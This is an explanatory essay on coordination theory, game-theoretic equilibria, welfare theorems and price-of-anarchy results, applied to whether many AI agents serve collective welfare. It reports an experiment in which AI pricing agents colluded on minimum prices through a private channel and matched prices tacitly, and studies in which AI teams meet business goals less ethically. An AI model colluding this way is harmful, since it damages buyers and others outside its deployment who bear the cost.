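# Coordination theory and the alignment of many interacting agents with collective welfare

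## What does it mean for agents acting separately to serve the whole?

Coordination theory studies how separate decision-makers fit their actions together, and what goes wrong when they fail to. It comes mostly from game theory and economics, with contributions from philosophy, organisation studies and computer science. The decision-makers, or agents, can be drivers choosing a road, firms setting prices or states sharing a fishery. They can also be AI agents, which are software systems that pursue a goal over many steps for the person or company that deploys them. Most AI agents are now large language models with access to tools.

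In all these cases, nobody controls the joint result. Each agent picks its own action, and what it gets also depends on what the others pick. Sometimes this works out well for everyone. But the AI Safety Book's *Collective Action Problems* points out that intelligent agents can also act rationally in their own interest and together produce an outcome that none of them wants. Predicting which will happen requires a few definitions and some small worked cases.

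### Games, equilibria and two yardsticks

Game theorists use the word *game* for any situation in which each agent's result depends on the others' choices as well as its own. A description of a game lists the players, the actions open to each, and a *payoff* for every player at every combination of actions. A payoff is a number that represents how much a player wants an outcome. It can stand for money, minutes saved or patients cured.

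A *locally rational agent* picks the best available action for its own objective, given what it knows and what it expects the others to do. That objective need not be selfish. Two famine charities that care only about helping the hungry can both be locally rational when they bid against each other for the same trucks.

An action is a *best response* if no other action would give the player a higher payoff against what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which every player's choice is a best response to the rest, so no player can do better by changing only its own choice. In the notation of *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024), the condition is uⁱ(s) ≥ uⁱ(s⁻ⁱ, t) for every player i and every alternative action t, where s is the full list of choices, s⁻ⁱ is everyone's choice except i's, and uⁱ is i's payoff.

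In *Convention* (1969), the philosopher David Lewis gives a plainer test for equilibrium, which is that nobody regrets his choice after learning how the others chose. Lewis adds that an equilibrium need not be good, because some or all of the agents might have done better if several of them had acted differently. Equilibrium rules out only that one agent could have done better by acting differently while the others' choices stayed the same.

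Equilibrium describes where agents settle, but judging whether that outcome is good requires a separate standard. One is the *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off. Another is *collective welfare*, a measure of how well everyone affected fares, most often the sum of their payoffs. The sum can rank outcomes that the Pareto test leaves unranked, but it counts a point for one player the same as a point for another. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten leaves every equilibrium and every Pareto improvement unchanged, but it may change which outcome has the highest sum. Building a defensible measure from conflicting preferences is itself a hard problem.

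### Three games, three ways to fail

In the tables that follow, the row player's payoff comes first.

The *prisoner's dilemma* takes its name from a story in which the police question two suspects separately. Each can cooperate with the other by staying silent or defect by confessing.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

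If Column cooperates, Row gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection is therefore *dominant*, meaning it is better whatever the other player does. The same is true for Column, so the only equilibrium is mutual defection, with a total payoff of 2, compared with 5, 5 and 6 for the other outcomes. Locally rational players therefore reach the only outcome in the table that leaves room for a Pareto improvement.

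Here the incentives themselves point the wrong way. More foresight does not help, since a player who is certain of the other's cooperation still gains 2 by defecting. A promise does not help either unless something enforces it. A fine of more than 2 on defection would, because cooperation would then be the better choice in both columns. (Repeated play can also change the calculation.)

The *stag hunt* looks similar but works quite differently. Skyrms's *The Stag Hunt* (2001) traces it to Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, where men hunting a deer must each stay at their post, and one of them sees a hare run past.

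| | Column hunts stag | Column hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row hunts stag** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Row hunts hare** | 3, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Column hunts stag, Row does best to hunt stag, getting 4 instead of 3. If Column hunts hare, Row does best to hunt hare, getting 3 instead of 1. The game has two equilibria in which the players choose definite actions. Both hunt stag, for a total of 8, or both hunt hare, for a total of 6, and both players prefer the first. Neither gains by abandoning a successful stag hunt, but each may doubt that the other will hunt stag. Let p be the probability Row assigns to Column hunting stag. Hunting stag then yields 4p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + 3p on average, which beats the safe 3 only when p exceeds 2/3. A hunter who thinks the other is 60% likely to hunt stag therefore does better to hunt hare.

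Lewis treats this threshold of confidence as a measure of how hard an equilibrium is to reach, and it is harder to reach when more people must cooperate. Suppose ten hunters face the same payoffs, the stag escapes if even one deserts, and each is 95% likely to stay. The chance that all nine others stay is 0.95⁹, or about 63%, so every hunter should leave. In Lewis's more extreme example, a millionaire offers to divide his fortune among a thousand men if each sends him $10. The millionaire will keep whatever arrives if even one man does not pay, so Lewis would not send his $10.

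Changing a single payoff can create or remove this problem. In a later Tanner lecture, Skyrms starts from a game he calls the Prisoner's Delight. Two cooperators get 3 each, a lone cooperator gets 1, a lone defector gets 2 and two defectors get 0, so cooperation is best whatever the partner does. If the payoff for mutual defection rises from 0 to 2, the game becomes a stag hunt, in which the best choice depends on what the partner does. A separate literature addresses the large question of which equilibrium agents then settle on.

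In the *battle of the sexes*, the players want to coordinate but disagree about where. The version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) has two people who want to have dinner together. Row prefers Luigi's and Column prefers Fabio's, but both would rather eat together at their less preferred restaurant than miss each other.

| | Column goes to Luigi's | Column goes to Fabio's |
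|---|---|---|
| **Row goes to Luigi's** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row goes to Fabio's** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both meetings are equilibria. Neither is a Pareto improvement on the other, and both give a total payoff of 3, so neither the Pareto criterion nor total payoff ranks one above the other. In a third equilibrium, the players randomise. If Column goes to Luigi's with probability q, Row expects 2q there and 1 − q at Fabio's. Row will randomise only if these are equal, which requires q = 1/3. By the same reasoning, Row goes to Luigi's with probability 2/3. They meet at each restaurant with probability 2/9 and miss each other the remaining 5/9 of the time. Each expects 2/3, which is fair but less than the 1 a player gets by giving in.

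The players do much better if they follow a single coin flip that both can see. If heads means Luigi's and tails means Fabio's, each player's expected payoff is 3/2, and neither has reason to ignore the result. The game theorist Robert Aumann named such an arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*, and a traffic light at a crossroads is another example.

A remedy for one of these failures may do nothing for another. The prisoners need different payoffs. The hunters already have good enough payoffs but need reason to trust each other, and the diners need a rule about who gives way. A bad outcome alone doesn't show which of these a group lacks.

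### Two meanings of "coordination theory"

The phrase has two sources that developed largely separately. The older is the study of how people coordinate their choices when more than one combination would work. Thomas Schelling, an economist who later won the Nobel prize, gave his students a puzzle that he published in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Two strangers must meet in New York tomorrow and cannot communicate. Where should each of them go, and when? According to the American Economic Association, many students chose noon under the clock at Grand Central Station. Schelling called such an answer a *focal point*, a solution that stands out although nobody has arranged it. He told Region Focus (2005), the magazine of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, that he had designed the exercise to find out whether people could coordinate without any communication. The payoffs don't favour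 Grand Central, since any place would do if both strangers went there, so the strangers coordinate by using something the payoffs leave out.

Schelling also placed games on a line from pure conflict, where one side's gain is the other's loss, to pure coordination, where the players' payoffs rise and fall together. Lewis studied games near the coordination end. His examples include two people rowing a boat, drivers choosing a side of the road, and a phone call that gets cut off, where one person must call back while the other waits. Lewis defines a *convention* as a regularity in behavior that solves a recurring coordination problem. People conform because they expect others to, and a different regularity would have worked if everyone had followed it. All this must also be *common knowledge*, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

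Lewis defined a *coordination equilibrium* to distinguish these cases. It is an outcome in which no one would have been better off if any one agent, themselves included, had acted differently. Both meetings in the restaurant game qualify. Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma does not, because each prisoner would have been better off if the other had stayed silent. The hare hunt is a borderline case that qualifies only because a hare hunter does not care what the other man does. For this reason, the philosopher Seumas Miller objected that hunting hare could not be a convention in Lewis's sense, which requires people to prefer that the others conform.

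In their survey *The Interdisciplinary Study of Coordination* (1994), Malone and Crowston wanted a framework that would carry over between companies, computer networks and even beehives. They defined coordination as "managing dependencies between activities", so there is nothing to coordinate where no activity depends on another. They sorted the dependencies by kind and listed ways of handling each.

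| Dependency | What links the activities | Some ways to manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | They need the same limited thing, such as a machine, a budget or a worker's time | First come, first served; priority order; a manager's decision; bidding |
| Producer and consumer | One makes what another uses | Notification, sequencing, stocks, standards |
| Simultaneity | They must happen at the same time, or must not | Scheduling, synchronisation |
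| Task and subtask | Together they serve one larger goal | Choosing the goal and dividing it up |

Assigning tasks to people counts as sharing a resource, their time. The link between producer and consumer has three parts. The product must be ready before its user can start, it must reach the user, and it must suit the use. Crowston, Rubleske and Howison (2005), in *Coordination Theory*, illustrate these parts with a restaurant. The customer waits until the food comes, the waiter carries it to the table, and taking the order ensures that it suits the customer. Knowing which part each job handles makes it possible to change the method. For example, a pager can alert the waiter when a dish is ready, which saves trips to the kitchen to check.

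Some critics object that a list like this is not a theory, since it contains no laws and predicts little. Crowston and colleagues partly agree. They call the list a "pattern model", which explains an event by fitting it to a known pattern.

Incentives are a more serious gap here. Malone and Crowston count conflict and competition as parts of coordination, but they observe that incentives matter far more among people than in software, because a programmer completely controls a program module's objectives. That was a fair description of most software in 1994, but it fits badly where AI agents belong to different owners with different aims, since no single programmer sets all the objectives. If three workers need the same machine, "first come, first served" is a good way to manage the dependency. Whether each worker would rather queue or push in is a further question about payoffs and equilibria,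 so the analysis needs both traditions.

### Whose welfare?

Lewis's list of coordination problems includes a few "contented oligopolists", large firms that share a market and must each set a new price whenever the cost of their raw material changes. Each firm tries to match the others' prices, because charging more would lose customers and charging less would provoke retaliation. This is an ordinary coordination problem for the firms, but it leaves out the interests of their customers.

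Leaving out people who are affected by a game but don't play it can change which outcome is best for the whole. Suppose the players in the prisoner's dilemma above are two sellers, who cooperate by holding a high price and defect by undercutting. Together, the sellers get 6 if both hold the price and 2 if both undercut. Suppose also that buyers gain 1 in total in the first case and 7 in the second. Counting both groups, the high price yields 7 and the low price 9, so the whole is better off when the sellers fail to cooperate. The total is larger at the low price because it brings in customers who value the product at more than it costs to make but less than the high price.

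The same thing happens with AI sellers. In experiments reported in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), Anthropic had three to eight agents compete on price. All had the same wholesale cost, and each aimed to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny through a public board of listings. The sellers coordinated excellently, but this harmed buyers. Economists call such a harm an *externality*, a cost or benefit that an agent's action puts on others and that the agent does not take into account.

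AI agents add another group to consider, because they usually act for a *principal*, whose payoffs need not match the agent's. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on the motorway gets 6, and a car alone on the beach road gets 2. Two cars on the motorway slow each other down and get 3 each, while two on the beach road get 0. Each car does better on the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it, for a total of 6. Splitting up would raise the total to 8, but it would not be a Pareto improvement, because the car on the beach road would get 2 instead of 3.

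But these are the cars' payoffs, which may differ from their passengers'. If one passenger would much rather look at the sea, a car that earns a high payoff by taking the motorway serves her badly. Even cars that shared their passengers' preferences exactly might not reach the highest total payoff for the passengers. Sourbut and colleagues prove that fully capable agents with such shared preferences, cooperating fully, reach an outcome that allows no Pareto improvement. That outcome need not have the highest total, because the agents' payoffs may give one passenger more weight than the passengers' own payoffs would.

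"Good for the whole" can mean good for the agents, for their principals, or for everyone affected by the agents' actions, so a claim that a group coordinates well is incomplete unless the person making it specifies which.

### Individual and collective alignment

An AI agent is *individually aligned* when it acts as its principal or its specification intends. A group of agents is *collectively aligned* when its joint results serve everyone affected. The prisoner's dilemma shows that individually aligned agents need not be collectively aligned. If two principals face the payoffs in that table and each has a perfectly loyal, perfectly competent agent, both agents defect, because defecting is better for each agent's principal whatever the other agent does. Both principals then get 1 when they could have had 3.

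The loss can be almost total. Sourbut and colleagues measure it as the gap in average payoff between the best possible outcome and the equilibrium, divided by the gap between everyone getting their best payoff and everyone getting their worst. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the loss is (3 − 1)/5, or 40%. With payoffs of 101, 100, 1 and 0, it is 99/101, or about 98%. They prove that the loss can be arbitrarily close to 100% in a game with two players, two actions and a single equilibrium, even when both agents are perfectly aligned with their principals and perfectly capable.

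Sourbut and colleagues use "collective alignment" more narrowly, for how far the agents' preferences agree with one another. This agreement is not enough either. They construct games in which, as the number of actions grows, the agents' preferences come arbitrarily close to perfect agreement, yet the only equilibrium still loses nearly everything. The agents also need a collective capability, such as commitments, communication or norms, that lets them reach outcomes better than the equilibrium they would otherwise fall into. The measure of collective alignment also leaves out outsiders, so a cartel of loyal pricing agents could score very well on it.

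Großmann argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) that aligned agents can form a harmful group, and that an aligned group can still do harm once it meets people, institutions and changing incentives. He concludes that alignment has to be established again at each level. His evidence includes *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo and colleagues, 2026), which counts an agent as aligned when it follows its own default opinion and shows that conformity can push a population to the opposite opinion. He also cites *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which found that teams of AI agents were better than single agents at meeting business goals but worse at meeting ethical standards.

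These experiments support a weaker claim than the proof does. Großmann notes that they define alignment in different ways and that none shows the single agents were perfectly aligned. A team's bad result might therefore come from flaws its members already had, which the group only brought out. The two loyal agents in the prisoner's dilemma have no such flaws, and their principals still end up with 1 each.

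## When does self-interest lead to a good collective result?

In the prisoner's dilemma, a loyal agent that defects raises its principal's payoff by 1 or 2 and lowers the other principal's payoff by 3 or 4. Self-interest does less harm when agents' actions don't lower others' payoffs, or when prices make agents pay for what they use. Economists and game theorists have proved several results showing when self-interest leads to a good collective outcome, each under its own conditions.

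### The first welfare theorem

The best-known result is about markets. In a *competitive equilibrium*, every good has a price, and at those prices each firm chooses its most profitable production plan. Each consumer chooses the bundle of goods she likes best among those she can afford, where her budget is the value of the goods she starts with plus her share of the firms' profits. Consumers' total demand for each good is no more than the amount available. The *first welfare theorem* is that every competitive equilibrium is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no Pareto improvement is possible.

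The proof takes only a few lines in the lecture notes *First Welfare Theorem* (2018), and it works by contradiction. Suppose that some other feasible allocation made one consumer better off and nobody worse off. A consumer who prefers her new bundle could not have afforded it, or she would have bought it already. A consumer who likes the new bundle exactly as much as the old one would have had to spend at least her whole budget on it, since with money left over she could have bought something slightly better. Added up over all consumers, the new bundles therefore cost more than all the budgets combined:

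Σ p·xᵢ > Σ p·ωᵢ + Σ p·yⱼ* ≥ Σ p·ωᵢ + Σ p·yⱼ

Here p is the list of prices, xᵢ is consumer i's new bundle and ωᵢ is what she started with. Firm j's equilibrium plan is yⱼ*, and yⱼ is its plan in the new allocation. The ≥ holds because the firms' equilibrium plans made as much profit as possible. So the new bundles are worth more than everything the economy would contain under the new allocation, which is therefore not feasible.

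The step about leftover money requires that consumers always want a little more of something. Suppose Anna starts with two units of firewood and Ben with two loaves of bread. Ben's utility is his firewood multiplied by his bread, while Anna is equally content with any combination of the two goods. At equal prices, one unit of each good for each person is a competitive equilibrium, and Ben's utility is 1. Giving Ben everything would raise his utility to 4 without making Anna worse off.

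Externalities cause a more damaging failure. Suppose Anna now values the two goods as Ben does, but her utility falls by the amount of firewood Ben has, because his smoke drifts into her garden. It is still an equilibrium for each of them to have one unit of each good, since Anna cannot choose how much Ben burns. Her utility is 1 − 1 = 0 and Ben's is 1. If Ben gave her a quarter of a unit of firewood for a third of a loaf, her utility would rise to 5/4 × 2/3 − 3/4 = 1/12, and Ben's would stay at 3/4 × 4/3 = 1. The market does not reach this Pareto improvement because Ben's smoke has no price.

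Another set of notes, *GE Analysis* (2025), gives two further conditions. Markets must be complete, meaning that every relevant good trades at a publicly known price, and all households and firms must take those prices as given. A monopolist violates the second condition because it can raise the price by selling less. The AI sellers in Anthropic's experiment also violated it, because they set their own prices and watched each other's.

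Buyers and sellers also need to have the same relevant information about what they trade. Greenwald and Stiglitz, in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, found that without this shared information an equilibrium is rarely Pareto optimal, even when compared only with what a government facing the same limits could achieve. Some tax could almost always make some people better off without making anyone worse off. Because imperfect information is so common, the theorem offers much less reassurance about real markets.

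Even where all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only Pareto optimality. An equilibrium in which one person owns nearly everything can be Pareto optimal, and it need not have the highest total welfare. By the *second welfare theorem*, a society can reach any Pareto-optimal allocation by first redistributing wealth and then letting people trade, provided that preferences and production possibilities are suitably convex (roughly, people like mixtures of goods and firms face no economies of scale).

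### How prices carry knowledge, and whether they settle

Nobody in the theorem sets the prices or explains them, and each consumer needs to know only her own tastes, her budget and the price list. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, thought the main merit of markets was how little each person needs to know. He was arguing against economists who believed a central authority could plan production. He granted that if one mind had all the facts, finding the best use of resources would be a matter of pure logic. But much of the useful knowledge is about particular times and places, such as an idle machine, a surplus stock or a half-empty ship, and it is scattered among many people. A planner who works from statistics loses this knowledge, because statistics lump together things that differ in location and quality.

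Leaving decisions to the people on the spot solves only part of the problem, since they also need to fit their plans to everyone else's. In Hayek's example, a new use for tin appears or a source of supply disappears. Either way the price rises, and users economise without knowing which happened. Some switch to substitutes, whose prices rise too, so the adjustment spreads to goods that contain no tin.

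Hayek's argument supports leaving choices with whoever has the local facts, and it applies to software agents as much as to shippers. But a price can convey only what somebody pays or charges for. If a tin mine poisons a river and owes nothing for it, tin users can't learn about the damage from the price.

Hayek conceded that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and that the system works less well as prices become more rigid. The adjustments may also fail to lead to an equilibrium at all. Arrow and Debreu proved in 1954 that a competitive equilibrium exists under very general conditions, but not that prices will reach it. Scarf (1960), in *Some Examples of Global Instability of the Competitive Equilibrium*, constructed an economy in which they do not.

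The economy has three goods and three consumers. The first consumer owns a unit of good 1 and wants goods 1 and 2 in equal amounts, like left and right shoes. The second owns a unit of good 2 and wants goods 2 and 3 in equal amounts, and the third owns a unit of good 3 and wants goods 3 and 1 in equal amounts. Each price rises in proportion to excess demand and falls in proportion to excess supply. In the only equilibrium, all three prices are equal.

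If prices start instead at 2, 1 and 1, the owner of good 1 sells it for 2 and can buy two-thirds of a unit of each good she wants. The owner of good 2 can buy half a unit of each good he wants, and the owner of good 3 can buy a third. Total demand is 1 for good 1, 7/6 for good 2 and 5/6 for good 3. So the price of good 2 rises and that of good 3 falls, which soon leaves good 1 in excess supply. The high price passes from good 1 to good 2, then to good 3, and back to good 1.

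The prices never stop changing, because the sum of their squares stays at 6 and their product stays at 2. At an equilibrium where the squares add up to 6, each price would be √2 and the product would be about 2.83, so the prices can never reach it.

These consumers are odd, but Scarf found similar instability with more ordinary preferences and concluded that it was relatively common. He also noted that prices converge from any starting point if all goods are *gross substitutes*, meaning that a rise in one price increases the demand for every other good.

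Scarf acknowledged that the cycles might come from his rule for changing prices, which no actual trader follows. Kumar and Shubik (2004) lend this some support in *Variations on the Theme of Scarf's Counter-Example*, where they found that the same equilibrium can be stable under one rule and unstable under another. But a laboratory experiment suggests that the cycles are not just an artefact of that rule. In *Global instability in experimental general equilibrium* (2004), participants traded in a double auction, where buyers and sellers both make offers, and nothing forced prices to follow Scarf's rule. Average prices still cycled or converged as his model predicts, and the cycles ran in the predicted direction.

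### One goal, different information

Participants in a market have conflicting aims, and each knows only part of the relevant information. *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner, studies the information problem without the conflict. It defines a *team* as a group whose members share one payoff but have different information and control different actions. No member can gain at another's expense, but the team can still fail to coordinate because each member may not know what the others know or will do.

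Suppose two salespeople work for one firm and care only about its profit. Filling one order costs the firm 20, and a second order costs another 40 because it requires overtime. Each salesperson receives one offer, which is equally likely to be 50 or 35, and must accept or refuse without knowing the other's offer. They can agree on rules in advance.

| Rule | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Both accept only offers of 50 | 25 |
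| Both accept every offer | 25 |
| One accepts every offer, the other only offers of 50 | 27.5 |
| Both see both offers before deciding | 28.75 |

If both are choosy, the firm gets nothing when both offers are 35. If neither is choosy, the firm pays for overtime to fill orders worth only 35. The best rule without communication makes one person choosy and the other not, even though the two are identical, and it works equally well whichever one is choosy. So although they agree completely about the goal, they need a way to decide which one will be choosy. The last row gives the value of communication, which is worthwhile only if it costs less than 1.25 per round.

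A team can also get stuck at the worse of two equilibria, as the hare hunters can. Suppose two members earn the team 4 if both use a new file format, 3 if both keep the old one, and 0 if their formats differ. If both use the old format, neither can raise the payoff by switching alone. Radner proved in 1962 that a team cannot get stuck this way if the shared payoff is a smooth, concave function of everyone's actions (shaped like a single rounded hill), subject to some technical conditions. The payoff in the file format example does not have this shape. Giving agents the same goal therefore removes the temptation to defect, but they still need conventions and communication.

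### Games in which selfish improvement must end

Agents with different goals can sometimes behave as if they shared one. This happens in a *potential game*, where a single function of everyone's choices, the *potential*, tracks how each player's payoff changes when that player alone switches. In an exact potential game, the potential changes by the same amount as the player's payoff. In an ordinal potential game, a weaker version, the two only have to change in the same direction. Robert Rosenthal found such functions for a large class of games in 1973, and Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley developed the general theory in 1996.

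Suppose players take turns, and each switches its choice only when that raises its own payoff. Every switch then raises the potential, so the group never returns to an earlier combination of choices. If there are finitely many combinations, the switching must end, and it can end only at a Nash equilibrium. The players don't need a coordinator, and they don't need to know the potential or each other's payoffs.

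Taking turns matters because agents that move simultaneously may never settle. If two jobs share one of two identical servers and both switch to the empty one at the same moment, they end up sharing again, and they can keep switching forever.

Rosenthal's games are *congestion games*, in which players choose among resources and the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. Suppose four jobs each choose a server. The delay on server A equals its number of users, while server B always has a delay of 4. Rosenthal's potential adds up the delays that jobs would face if they joined each server one after another. With three jobs on A and one on B, the potential is (1 + 2 + 3) + 4 = 10. When a job changes server, the potential changes by exactly the change in that job's own delay, so a move that shortens the job's delay also lowers the potential.

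| Jobs on A | Delay on A | Potential | Total delay of all four jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | 2 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| 4 | 4 | 10 | 16 |

If all the jobs start on B, three of them move to A in turn, cutting their own delays from 4 to 1, 2 and 3 as they arrive. The last job would have a delay of 4 on either server, so it has no reason to move. If all four start on A, none has a reason to leave. The total delay is therefore 13 or 16, although two jobs on each server would give 12. The third job to join A saves itself 1 but adds 1 to the delay of each of the two jobs already there. The potential records the saving and leaves out the harm. (How large such losses can get is a separate topic.)

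The prisoner's dilemma is also a potential game. If the potential is 0 when both players cooperate, 2 when one defects and 3 when both defect, every switch changes it by exactly what the switching player gains. Players who switch only to improve their own payoffs must eventually stop, and they stop at mutual defection, which has the lowest total payoff in the table. A potential therefore guarantees stability, but how good the stable point is for the group depends on how closely the potential follows collective welfare.

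The guarantee is still valuable for artificial agents, which often have little information. *Agentic Markets* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2025) points out that a pricing algorithm typically receives only the profit from the price it set. It cannot compute an equilibrium without data on its rivals' costs. The paper lists potential games among the cases in which learning algorithms are known to converge. Another case is games with *strategic complements*, where a higher action by one agent makes a higher action more attractive to the others. Outside such classes, learning agents may cycle or behave chaotically.

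### Repairing one fault while others remain

Real markets break many of the welfare theorem's conditions at once, and fixing only some of these faults does not necessarily improve the outcome. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster showed this in 1956 with their *theorem of the second best*, which states that if one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, it is no longer generally desirable to meet the others.

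*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) stresses that the theory's mathematics applies beyond markets. When someone maximises F(x₁, …, xₙ) subject to a limit G(x₁, …, xₙ) = 0, the rate at which any two variables trade off in F equals, at the best point, the rate at which they trade off in G. If an added constraint forces this equality to fail for one pair, that constraint usually involves the other variables too, so it changes the conditions for their best values as well. Wiens borrows Amartya Sen's example that a person who prefers red wine to white may still prefer white to a mixture of the two, though the mixture is closer to red.

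For example, suppose a monopolist pollutes. Buyers will take Q units at a price of 12 − Q, and each unit costs 2 to make and does 4 worth of harm to the neighbours. Total welfare is the buyers' surplus, the firm's profit and any tax revenue, minus the harm to the neighbours.

| Policy | Output | Price | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave both faults | 5 | 7 | 17.5 |
| Introduce competition only | 10 | 2 | 10 |
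| Tax pollution at 4 per unit only | 3 | 9 | 13.5 |
| Do both | 6 | 6 | 18 |

The monopolist restricts output to keep its price up, which also limits pollution. Competition alone doubles the pollution. The tax alone equals the harm exactly, but it cuts an output that was already slightly too low. Either change by itself lowers total welfare, but the two together raise it. With harm of 1 per unit instead of 4, competition alone would raise total welfare from 32.5 to 40, so the theorem doesn't imply that monopolies should generally be left alone.

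Economists disagree about what to do when the numbers are unknown. Yew-Kwang Ng argued that a policymaker with no idea which way the other faults push does best on average to follow the ideal rule for the market at hand. Lipsey (2017), in *Economic Policy With and Without Maximizing Rules*, replied that this works only if the market already follows that rule, which is rare. In other markets, he argued, a policymaker who cannot tell which direction is an improvement should expect a small change to do harm. In the pollution example, one more unit of output than the monopolist's 5 would raise welfare by 0.5 and one fewer would lower it by 1.5, so choosing between them at random would lower welfare by 0.5 on average. Lipsey did not take the theorem to mean that policymakers should do nothing until someone has worked out the best policy for the whole economy. He did not object to taxing heavy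 polluters, for example, but he rejected using the ideal rules to guide piecemeal change. That seems right to me only when the policymaker lacks the relevant information, and anyone who can measure the pollution and the markup should use the measurements.

The same caution applies to improving agents one at a time. If two of the four jobs have a defect and never check server A, they stay on B, and the total delay is 12, the lowest possible. Repairing one of them makes it better at its own task, since it moves to A and cuts its delay from 4 to 3, but the total rises to 13. The defect had compensated for the fact that no job bears the delay it causes others.

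Faults in two different agents can also offset each other. If a supplier's agent always ships 80% of what is ordered, a buyer's agent that has learned to order 125 units when it needs 100 receives the right amount. Correcting only the buyer's agent would leave the buyer 20 units short, and correcting only the supplier's agent would leave the buyer with 25 too many.

Developers can safely repair agents separately when total welfare is the sum of each agent's separate effect, because improving one agent then doesn't change what the others contribute. When the agents' actions interact, testing the repaired agent alone can't show whether the repair helped. The developer has to measure the whole group's result with the other agents' remaining faults in place, and may have to change several agents together.

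## How much can be lost when each agent chooses for itself?

The four jobs that picked their own servers ended up with a total delay of 13 or 16, when 12 was possible. Computer scientists have found limits on such losses for many kinds of game, and some of these limits hold for any number of agents.

### The worst equilibrium and the best

In *Worst-case equilibria*, Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou (1999) proposed dividing the total cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible total cost, a ratio now called the *price of anarchy*. For the four jobs it is 16/12, or 4/3. A ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is as good as anything a central planner could arrange. Where agents have payoffs instead of costs, researchers usually report the worst equilibrium's welfare as a fraction of the best possible welfare, so a lower number is worse. In the prisoner's dilemma this fraction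 is 2/6.

Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had the internet in mind, where no authority directs the traffic. In the later journal version, *Worst-case Equilibria* (2009), they explain that computer scientists already measured what a system loses from a lack of information or computing power, and that they wanted to do the same for a lack of coordination. In their simplest case, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. It is an equilibrium for both to choose at random, and they then pick the same link half the time. The load on the busier link therefore averages 3/2, whereas it would be 1 if the users split up. Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou prove that, for two identical links and any number of users, the ratio of the average busiest load at equilibrium to the lowest possible busiest load never exceeds 3/2.

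The *price of stability* is the cost of the best equilibrium divided by the lowest possible cost. For the jobs, it is 13/12. Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues argue in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation* that this is the better measure when a designer can propose a solution that each user then accepts or leaves. Suppose k users need the same connection and split the cost of any link they share. One link costs 1 and another costs k. If all of them use the expensive link, each pays 1, and a user who moved to the cheap link alone would also pay 1. So they may all stay on the expensive link, and together pay k times the lowest possible cost. It is also an equilibrium for everyone to use the cheap link, so the price of stability is 1.

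A designer can't always do that well. Suppose the shared link costs slightly more than 1, and each user also has a private link, which costs 1 for the first user, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. With ten users on the shared link, each pays slightly more than 1/10, so the tenth user leaves for her private link. The others' shares then rise to slightly more than 1/9, so the ninth leaves, and so on until everyone is on a private link. The total cost rises from about 1 to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10, or about 2.9.

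Anshelevich and colleagues prove that this example is the worst possible for equal cost sharing. They start from the cheapest network and let users switch in turn whenever switching saves them money. These switches never raise Rosenthal's potential, which is always between the total cost and 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k times the total cost. The equilibrium that the users reach therefore costs at most that multiple of the cheapest network's cost. The multiple grows slowly, to about 5.2 for a hundred users.

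### Two roads and a shortcut

The best-known example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers must get from one town to another by either a wide road or a narrow one. The wide road always takes an hour. The narrow road takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, so it is never slower than the wide one. Every driver therefore takes the narrow road and spends an hour.

If a planner sent a fraction x along the narrow road, the average time would be x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x². This is lowest at x = 1/2, where half the drivers take half an hour, the other half take an hour, and the average is 3/4 of an hour. The price of anarchy is therefore 1 ÷ 3/4 = 4/3. The planner's split is a Pareto improvement on the equilibrium, since half the drivers save time and nobody takes longer. But it isn't stable, because any driver on the wide road could save half an hour by switching.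 She would also add half an hour in total to the other drivers' journeys, which she has no reason to consider unless she pays a toll for it.

The mathematician Dietrich Braess found that an additional road can make everyone slower. Suppose drivers can choose between two routes. One starts with a narrow road, which takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it, and ends with a wide road, which always takes an hour. The other has the wide road first and the narrow road second. Drivers split evenly, and each takes 1/2 + 1 = 3/2 hours. Then the government builds a shortcut that takes no time, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. A narrow road never takes more than an hour, so a driver can't lose by using both narrow roads and skipping the wide ones. When everyone does this, each narrow road takes an hour and the trip takes 2. No driver can do better by going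 back to an old route, since that would also take 2 hours.

The best possible average is still 3/2, so the price of anarchy is again 4/3, and closing the shortcut would save every driver half an hour. *Inequality in Congestion Games with Learning Agents* (Michailidis, Ghebreab and Santos, 2026) cites observations of the paradox in New York, Boston and Seoul.

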